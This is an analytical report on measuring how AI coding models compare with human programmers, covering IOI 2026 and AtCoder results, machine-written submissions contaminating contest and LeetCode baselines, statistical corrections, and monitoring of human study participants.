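| Croatian Open Competition | 13 | Online, open to anyone | Yes |
| USA Computing Olympiad | 22 | Online | No |
| Eight others | 29 | Finals and earlier rounds | All but one |

Zou and colleagues count 46 contests with human results. Thirteen of these (28%) are Croatian rounds, all held after ChatGPT's release. If machine-written entries moved GPT-5's percentile by 10 points in every Croatian round, its overall average would change by just under 3 points. The data are public, so a researcher can leave those rounds out. The 29 contests in the last row need checking one by one, because they include qualifying rounds as well as finals.

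Zou and colleagues also give GPT-5 an Elo-style rating of 2414, which they calculated from the contestants' Codeforces ratings. Those ratings come from online rounds, so they may have drifted even if the olympiad was supervised. The percentile avoids this problem because it uses only the contest scores.

Test leakage seems limited, because the models' success rates did not drop sharply on problems published after their training data ended, and GPT-5's accepted programs had little in common with the official solutions. But the results date from October 2025, so they don't cover models released in 2026. More recent evidence comes from individual contests.

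### Nvidia's system on the IOI 2026 problems

The 2026 IOI, held in Tashkent in August, drew nearly 400 participants from more than 90 countries and regions, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Nvidia ran its system on the problems during the contest, before they became public, which rules out test leakage. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the top contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. The threshold for a gold medal was 361.12, and about one contestant in twelve receives one.

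Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that the system had the same two five-hour sessions and limit of 50 submissions per problem as the contestants, and no internet access. However, it was not an official entrant, and the IOI did not supervise the run. It also had far more computing power, using up to 760 GPUs. For each problem, it generated 200 programs in each of four rounds and 1,000 in a fifth. It submitted ten from each round and used their scores to guide the next. The Nvidia team therefore calls the result a comparison between a whole system and people under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources.

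On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the model averaged 304 points when it wrote one program per problem and 502 when it had five rounds of generating and correcting programs. That year's gold threshold was 438.3.

The system's lead over the best contestant is less certain than its lead over the gold threshold. After the contest, the team ran a simpler version of the procedure five times on the 2026 problems. It averaged 521.7, but its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run finished below Xu's 498.27. Xu, who said the first day had not gone well, may also have been able to score higher.

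Other 2026 tests show how much the result depends on the set-up. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with official IOI scores on problems from past years. The model scored below the average contestant on every task except Prisoner Challenge, where it beat the average by 28.6 points out of 100 and finished 10.2 points behind the gold medallists. The study warns that this was not a head-to-head comparison, because the model and the contestants worked under very different conditions. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 worked through repeated sessions of solving, reviewing and checking, and reached the gold threshold on the 2026 problems. The models and problems differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the set-up alone. But a claim that GPT-5.5 is worse than the average IOI contestant would apply only to one way of using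 the model.

### OpenAI at the AtCoder World Tour Finals

IOI contestants are still at school, so the best of them are not necessarily the best programmers in the world. The annual AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo have no age limit. They have an algorithm division, where problems have exact answers, and a heuristic division, where contestants compete for the highest score on a single optimisation problem.

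In 2025, an OpenAI model came second in the heuristic division after working alone for ten hours under the contestants' rules, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. In July 2026, OpenAI won both divisions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that its system solved all five algorithm problems in the seven-hour contest, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem meant to favour people, but OpenAI won that division easily. Przemysław Dębiak, who had beaten the model in 2025, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score.

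Both wins came in exhibition matches at an event that OpenAI sponsored. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports this for the algorithm division. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* gives the rules for the heuristic match, which required at least five minutes between submissions. The final ranking was based on running each entrant's last valid program on new inputs, so nobody could win by tuning a program to the tests used during the match. The rules did not limit the AI agent's hardware.

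It is less clear how strictly the human finalists in the heuristic division were kept from using AI. The "Human vs. AI" billing implies that they worked without it, but AtCoder still broadly allowed AI in its ordinary optimisation contests that month. The match also ran over two days with submissions closed overnight, which is harder to supervise than a single session. If some finalists did use AI, OpenAI's win would be more impressive, but the finalists would not be an unaided baseline.

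### What a rank among finalists can establish

Finalists are few and highly selected. Before the 2026 World Finals, ICPC counted 60,948 students in 251 regional competitions. Each country sends at most four contestants to the IOI, usually after several rounds of national selection. Zou and colleagues found Codeforces ratings for 253 contestants at the 2024 IOI, and the median was 2116. In *CodeElo*, a rating of 1571 put a user in the 89th percentile on Codeforces.

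A high rank in such a field is strong evidence that a system is very good at contest problems. A system that outscores every IOI contestant would almost certainly outscore a typical programmer on the same problems. But the rank doesn't show by how much, because typical programmers didn't take part. If most of them would score under 50 points, a system that scores 100 and one that scores 535 would both beat nearly all of them.

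A low rank is even less informative about typical programmers. If 400 finalists were all rated 2116, then by the Elo formula a model rated 1500 would beat about 11 of them on average, and a model rated 1200 would beat about 2. A 300-point gap is a large difference in skill on Codeforces, but here it would separate the two models by only about nine places near the bottom of the table. A real final includes some weaker contestants, which would spread the models out a little more, but a study of mid-level models would still need more mid-level contestants.

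The number of finalists matters less than the number of problems. If a model beats 75% of 400 contestants, the margin of error from the number of contestants is only about 4 percentage points. But the IOI has six problems, and a single one that happens to suit the model, or not to, can change its ranking a lot. Averaging over many contests, as *LiveOIBench* does, reduces this effect more than adding contestants to a single contest.

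With only 12 finalists, luck plays a larger part. If OpenAI's system had been only as good as each of the 12 people in the algorithm division, it would have had a 1 in 13 chance of winning. The two problems that only the system solved are better evidence of its superiority than first place alone.

Contest results also cover a narrow kind of programming, with short, precisely stated problems and scores based on tests. Neither the IOI nor the AtCoder result shows how a system compares with people at maintaining a large program or working out what a customer wants.

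### Recruiting and monitoring programmers

Researchers who want to compare a model with ordinary programmers can recruit some, give them the same tasks as the model and watch them work. This is slower than downloading contest results, but the researchers can choose the people, the tasks and the rules.

Researchers must first decide whom the sample should represent. They might define the population as professional Python programmers with at least two years' experience, then invite people at random from a list of them. Advertising for volunteers is easier, but it may attract people who enjoy coding puzzles or have time to spare. Either way, the researchers should report how many people they invited, how many took part and how many dropped out.

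Pay affects how hard people try. Contestants compete for medals or ratings, whereas someone on a flat fee has little reason to improve a program once it passes the tests. If the study compares running times, it should reward programmers for fast programs and ask the model for fast code too. The programmers and the model should also have the same time limit. Unfinished tasks should count as failures for both, because leaving them out would drop people who give up from the baseline, as happens with a LeetCode percentile.

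### Enforcing a ban on AI

Telling participants not to use AI isn't enough. Codeforces contestants break such a rule even though they risk losing their results, and a paid participant working from home may risk less. A bonus for good work makes cheating more tempting.

The safest option is to follow the IOI and have participants work on supplied computers in a supervised room, with internet access limited to the test system and permitted documentation. In remote studies, researchers can record participants' screens and log what they paste into the editor. A screen recording won't show a phone beside the keyboard, but a long pause followed by a complete, correct program may indicate outside help. Researchers can also check by asking participants to explain their code afterwards.

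Even a few undetected AI users can distort the result. Yao cites an experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot finished a programming task 55.8% faster than those without it. Suppose people working alone take 100 minutes on average, and a quarter of the "unaided" group secretly use a tool that cuts their time by the same percentage. The group's average falls to about 86 minutes. A model-based system that took 90 minutes would look slower than unaided people, although it was faster.

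The mixture formula also applies here, with π as the share of participants who used AI against the rules. If a model beats 63% of the group and the researchers are confident that no more than 5% used AI, it beats between 61% and 66% of those who didn't. In a monitored study, researchers can base that maximum on recordings of everyone in the sample.

Researchers may want to exclude anyone they catch cheating, but this can make the baseline too strong if weaker programmers are more likely to cheat. Reporting the result with and without those participants shows how much excluding them changes it. Researchers who plan to exclude people should also set the criteria before anyone looks at the scores.

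### A declared AI-assisted group

A second group can use AI openly, which gives the study a baseline for people working with their usual tools. Assigning participants to the two groups at random lets the researchers measure how much the tools help. The researchers should record the model and version, since a result with one assistant may not hold for another.

Studies that let participants use AI also need to record how they use it. Yao describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning a new Python library. Access to AI lowered their average score on a later quiz. Within the AI group, those who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who had the AI write or debug the code scored far lower. The participants chose how to use the tool, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. The experiment still shows that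 "with AI" can cover very different ways of working.

In three field experiments that Yao cites, an AI coding assistant increased the number of tasks developers completed, and the less experienced developers gained most. An AI-assisted baseline made up mainly of junior programmers could therefore show a larger benefit from AI than one made up of senior programmers.

Many members of the unaided group will normally work with AI, and they may have lost some of the skills they no longer practise. Yao cites a medical example in which doctors' detection rate for a type of growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in colonoscopies done without AI after their hospitals introduced AI assistance. If programmers respond similarly, an unaided group recruited in 2026 will do worse than the same people would have done in 2021. A study of this group would still measure what they can do without AI today, but a model's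 growing lead over such groups could come partly from people getting worse.

### Cost and sample size

A monitored study with a few dozen participants can give a more precise answer than a platform pool with thousands of submissions, though the pool costs almost nothing. The table compares them for a hypothetical model that beats 63% of each baseline. For the recruited groups, each person writes one program, and the range is an approximate 95% confidence interval. The cost is based on two hours' work per person at an illustrative $60 an hour. The ranges for the platform pools are those calculated earlier, which allow for up to 30% of the submissions being machine-written.

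| Baseline | Share of unaided people or entries beaten | Participants' pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 recruited programmers | 42–84% | $2,400 |
| 50 recruited programmers | 50–76% | $6,000 |
| 180 recruited programmers | 56–70% | $21,600 |
| Platform pool, nothing known about the machine-written entries | 47–90% | None |
| Platform pool, speed of the machine-written entries measured | 63–77% | None |

If nobody knows how fast a platform pool's machine-written entries are, about 20 monitored people give as narrow a range as the pool does, whatever its size. If researchers measure that speed, they would need about 180 monitored people to match the pool. Recruiting and supervising people and reviewing the recordings would add to the cost, perhaps by more than the pay.

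Recruiting four times as many programmers would halve the width of the confidence interval, whereas collecting four times as many platform submissions would not narrow the bounds. But the confidence interval covers only random error. If the recruits are unusually good or bad programmers, the estimate from a larger sample drawn in the same way will be wrong by about as much.

Researchers with a small budget can combine the two methods by giving 50 recruits some of the platform problems they use. If the model beats 80% of the corrected platform pool but only 55% of the recruits, the difference is too large to be due to chance alone. Either the correction is wrong or the two groups have different skills. A short test of older problems, with human solutions from before 2021, could help show which.

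## Reporting a comparison, with a worked example

Because monitoring programmers is expensive, many studies will keep using platform pools. These studies can still support useful claims if researchers estimate the share of machine-written submissions, correct the percentile and publish their assumptions. The example below uses invented numbers.

### From raw data to a corrected percentile

A researcher wants to compare the speed of a model's C++ code with that of people's code. The researcher picks 100 Codeforces problems from before June 2021 and downloads 100 accepted C++ submissions for each, all from 2025. The model solves every problem. On the researcher's machine, its programs run faster than 7,000 of the 10,000 submissions, so its percentile, P, is 70.

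A detector flags 2,300 of the submissions, or 23%. To measure the detector's errors, the researcher runs it on two more sets of 500 programs each, written for the same problems. One set contains submissions from before June 2021, and the detector flags 25 of them, a false positive rate of 5%. The researcher generated the other set with models popular in 2025, and the detector flags 400, a sensitivity of 80%. The formula for correcting a detector's count gives a machine share, π, of (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 24%. *Who is using AI to code?* uses the same calculation for code on GitHub. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers and adds a confidence interval.

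The pool therefore contains about 2,400 machine-written programs and 7,600 human ones. If nobody knows how fast the machine-written programs are, the tested model could have beaten all of them or none, so it beat between 4,600 and 7,000 of the human programs, or 61% to 92% of them.

The 500 generated programs can narrow that range. The tested model's programs run faster than 250 of them, so M, the share of machine-written programs the model beats, is 50%. That implies about 1,200 wins against machine-written submissions and 5,800 against human ones. The model therefore beats about 76% of the human programs.

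### Testing the assumptions

With 500 programs in each test set, π has a 95% range of roughly 21.5% to 26.5%, which moves the corrected figure by less than a point either way. The detector's sensitivity is a bigger worry than random error, because users may have edited their machine-written code in ways the generated programs don't reflect. The table repeats the calculation for three sensitivities.

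| Sensitivity | Machine share (π) | Human programs beaten if M = 50% | Human programs beaten if M is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 80% | 55–100% |
| 80% | 24% | 76% | 61–92% |
| 90% | 21% | 75% | 62–89% |

The false positive rate has to match the programming language of the submissions. *From Tokens to Files* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-involved code, found that the rate in the worst language was about ten times the overall rate. If the 5% false positive rate in the example were an average over many languages and the true rate for C++ were 20%, π would be only 5% and the corrected figure 71%. Measuring the rate on old C++ submissions to the same problems avoids this mistake.

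A researcher can also check the estimate of π by changing the detector's threshold. The flagged share may move a lot, as it did for Ji and colleagues, but π should stay about the same if the researcher remeasures both error rates at each threshold. If the estimates differ widely, at least one of the error rates doesn't apply to the pool.

The correction also needs a detector that separates human-written code from machine-written code well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable otherwise. In the example, sensitivity exceeds the false positive rate by 75 points, so a one-point error in the flagged share changes π by 1.3 points. If sensitivity were 35% and the false positive rate 20%, the same error would change π by 6.7 points.

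Sometimes the remaining uncertainty is too large to support any claim. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected for an automatic scorer's errors and estimated the difference between two test conditions at between −14.6 and +19.7 percentage points. Because that range included zero, the study concluded that the correction could not support a headline claim. Similarly, a range that includes 50% can't support a claim that a model beats most human submissions.

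### The sentence the data allow

The researcher could write, "On 100 Codeforces problems from before June 2021, the model's C++ programs ran faster than an estimated 75–80% of the accepted human-written submissions from 2025."

The next sentence should give the uncorrected 70%, the estimated machine share of 21–33% and the measured M of 50%. It should also say that the range would be 55–100% if M had not been measured. The claim is about submissions, not programmers. Giving the age of the problems warns readers that the model may have seen them in training.

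The weaker claim that the model beats more than half of the human submissions needs fewer assumptions. It holds in every row of the table, even if M is unknown. It remains true as long as π is below 40%, which means the detector's sensitivity only has to be above 50%.

These figures apply to the 100 problems in the study. To show how much the result might change with other problems, the researcher can repeatedly draw 100 problems at random from the set, allowing duplicates, and recalculate the result each time. Rua and colleagues did this 10,000 times when comparing models. They drew whole problems rather than individual results, because results for the same problem in different languages tend to be similar.

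### The steps in order

1. Decide which people the claim is about, and whether it concerns their work with or without AI.
2. Record when users sent in the submissions, when the download took place, how many submissions there are and which language they use.
3. Save a copy of the pool, so that later submissions can't change the result.
4. Test the model's programs on a local machine where possible, which also keeps them out of the public pool.
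5. Run an unchanged control program at the start and end of the tests.
6. Estimate π, using a detector tested on old human code and newly generated code.
7. Report the original percentile and the bounds, along with a corrected figure if M is known.
8. Repeat the comparison against a cleaner baseline.

The researcher should choose the range of sensitivities before seeing the result, because afterwards it would be tempting to pick the range that gives the model 80% instead of 75%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, recommends publicly registering the analysis plan, the decision rules and the expected performance against the baseline before running a test.

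Saving the pool is most useful if others can reuse it. *The Illusion of Safety* released its scripts and a table of every tool's results for each program, so other researchers can test new models on the same tasks or new tools on the same code. If the pool can't be republished, a list of submission numbers would let others download the same programs, as long as the platform keeps them.

In the example, the 500 old submissions can also serve as the cleaner baseline. Suppose the model's programs run faster than 375 of them, or 75%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. That is close to the corrected 76% and makes the uncorrected 70% look too low. A change in the skill of Codeforces users could explain the difference between the two baselines, but test leakage can't, because the model's programs are the same in both comparisons.

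### Using a control program

On LeetCode, the researcher should record the control program's running time and percentile. If the running time rises, the judge has probably slowed down. If the time stays the same but the percentile falls, the pool has gained faster programs. Such a record could have explained why Copilot's percentile fell from 77 to 54 in *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode*.

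One submission at the start and one at the end aren't enough, because LeetCode's timings are noisy. With a coefficient of variation of about 9%, as in that study, estimating a change in running time to within 5% takes about 25 submissions at each end. The researcher could submit five programs for different problems, five times each at the start and again at the end, which adds only ten entries to any one pool. The programs should include fast, average and slow ones, because a small change in running time can move an average program past many others but hardly affect the rank of a very slow one.

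Controls are easier to run on a local machine. Rua and colleagues accept an additional machine only if a fixed program's median running time and energy use are within 5% of those on the first machine. A researcher could apply the same limit to a control program's results at the start and end of a study. If they differ by more than that, the safest response is to repeat the affected tests. Subtracting the control's change from the model's percentile doesn't work, because the same slowdown can lower one program's percentile by 20 points and another's by 2. Testing several models in random order prevents a gradual slowdown from mainly affecting the model tested last.

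### Describing the people in the baseline

The term "human baseline" covers people with very different access to AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, presents its human baseline as a response to the shortage of non-AI baselines. But the two participants on each task could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The benchmark reports that its agent trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks, but the person behind that attempt had AI help. The 424 participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) could use AI to search for information but were not supposed to rely on it exclusively.

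A baseline that includes AI use can still be valid if the study clearly defines that use. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures judgement in experimental research, gave its experts and the models under test the same AI coder, but didn't let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Differences between the experts' and models' scores should therefore mostly reflect judgement rather than coding speed.

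Published reporting standards vary in how directly they address machine-written submissions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, and says that much of it also applies to other fields. Under this standard, a report with a human baseline must give the number of participants, their qualifications, and the time and resources they had. For full credit, it must also explain how researchers recruited and motivated them, and mention any sign that participants didn't follow instructions.

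The STREAM checklist has no separate question about AI use, so a report would have to cover it under resources. The standard's sample text does this, describing participants who had unrestricted internet access but no AI assistance tools. Under that wording, secret AI use would count as a failure to follow instructions.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is more direct, and recommends monitoring participants' AI use, screening them for earlier experience with AI and keeping AI use from spreading to the group meant to work without it. One way to limit that spread is to assign whole groups, such as offices, to work with or without AI, so that colleagues are less likely to share tools.

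*ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, shows how researchers can collect this information. It told participants not to use AI unless a task allowed it, and asked on each answer form whether they had used it. It also asked people hired through the freelance site Upwork to turn on screen capture so that the researchers could check.

Such checks matter even when a recruitment service promises human participants. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of people recruited through Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove that they used a model, but many people would use one by copying and pasting.

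Researchers can't apply these checks to past submissions on a platform, but they can still say that the submitters may have used AI and that nobody monitored them.

### Warning signs for readers

A reader can often spot a weak comparison from what the study reports about its pool.

| Warning sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| No collection date | Readers can't tell which AI tools people had |
| "Human" used for all submissions | The study may not have checked who wrote them |
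| A live percentile | Nobody can recreate the pool later |
| No pool size | The study's own submissions may have changed the pool |
| A percentile over solved problems only | Failures don't lower the model's score |

EvoCodeBench has three of these signs: it uses a live percentile, calls all submissions "human", and averages over solved problems only. Zhang and colleagues also say the results show how many humans a system outperforms, although LeetCode's percentiles count submissions rather than people.

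Writers can switch from "submissions" to "humans" within a paragraph. Wang and colleagues correctly explain that LeetCode compares a program's running time with other users' submissions, then describe this as a comparison with "human-written code at a global scale".

A study is easier to correct when it states its assumption, as *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode* does for its 73% figure. A reader who thinks at most 10% of the submissions were machine-written can calculate, without access to the pool, that the model beat between 70% and 81% of the human ones. That range doesn't account for LeetCode's timing problems.

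### When the correction is worth the work

The error is negligible when the machine share is low or when the model beats machine-written entries about as often as it beats the whole pool. For example, with a percentile of 70 and a machine share of 24%, an M of 65% would change the result by less than 2 points. Researchers might reasonably object that correcting such a small error is too much work.

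A calculation can show whether measuring M is worthwhile. If a detector flags 2% of a pool and catches at least 60% of machine-written code, π is at most 0.02 / 0.60, or 3.3%. A model at the 70th percentile then beats between 69% and 72% of the human entries, whatever M is. The researcher can report that range without measuring M.

The correction matters more when a result is close to a threshold. Suppose 30% of a pool is machine-written, mostly by older chatbots, and a model beats 55% of the whole pool and 80% of the machine-written entries. It then beats only 44% of the human entries, so the claim that it is faster than most human submissions is wrong.

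Machine-written submissions in the baseline can also reverse the order of two models. In the worked example, the tested model has a percentile of 70 and beats 76% of the human programs. A second model has a percentile of 72, but if it beats 90% of the machine-written programs, it beats only 66% of the human ones.

Much of the extra work is computer time. Rua and colleagues report that adding a model to their LeetCode tests, which cover 99 problems in seven languages, costs $8.11 and takes 22 hours on average. In the worked example, running each of the 10,000 submissions seven times would take about 19 hours at one second per run. The researcher has to estimate π only once for a saved pool. For each later model, the researcher needs only that model's programs and a new measurement of M, using the same 500 generated programs.
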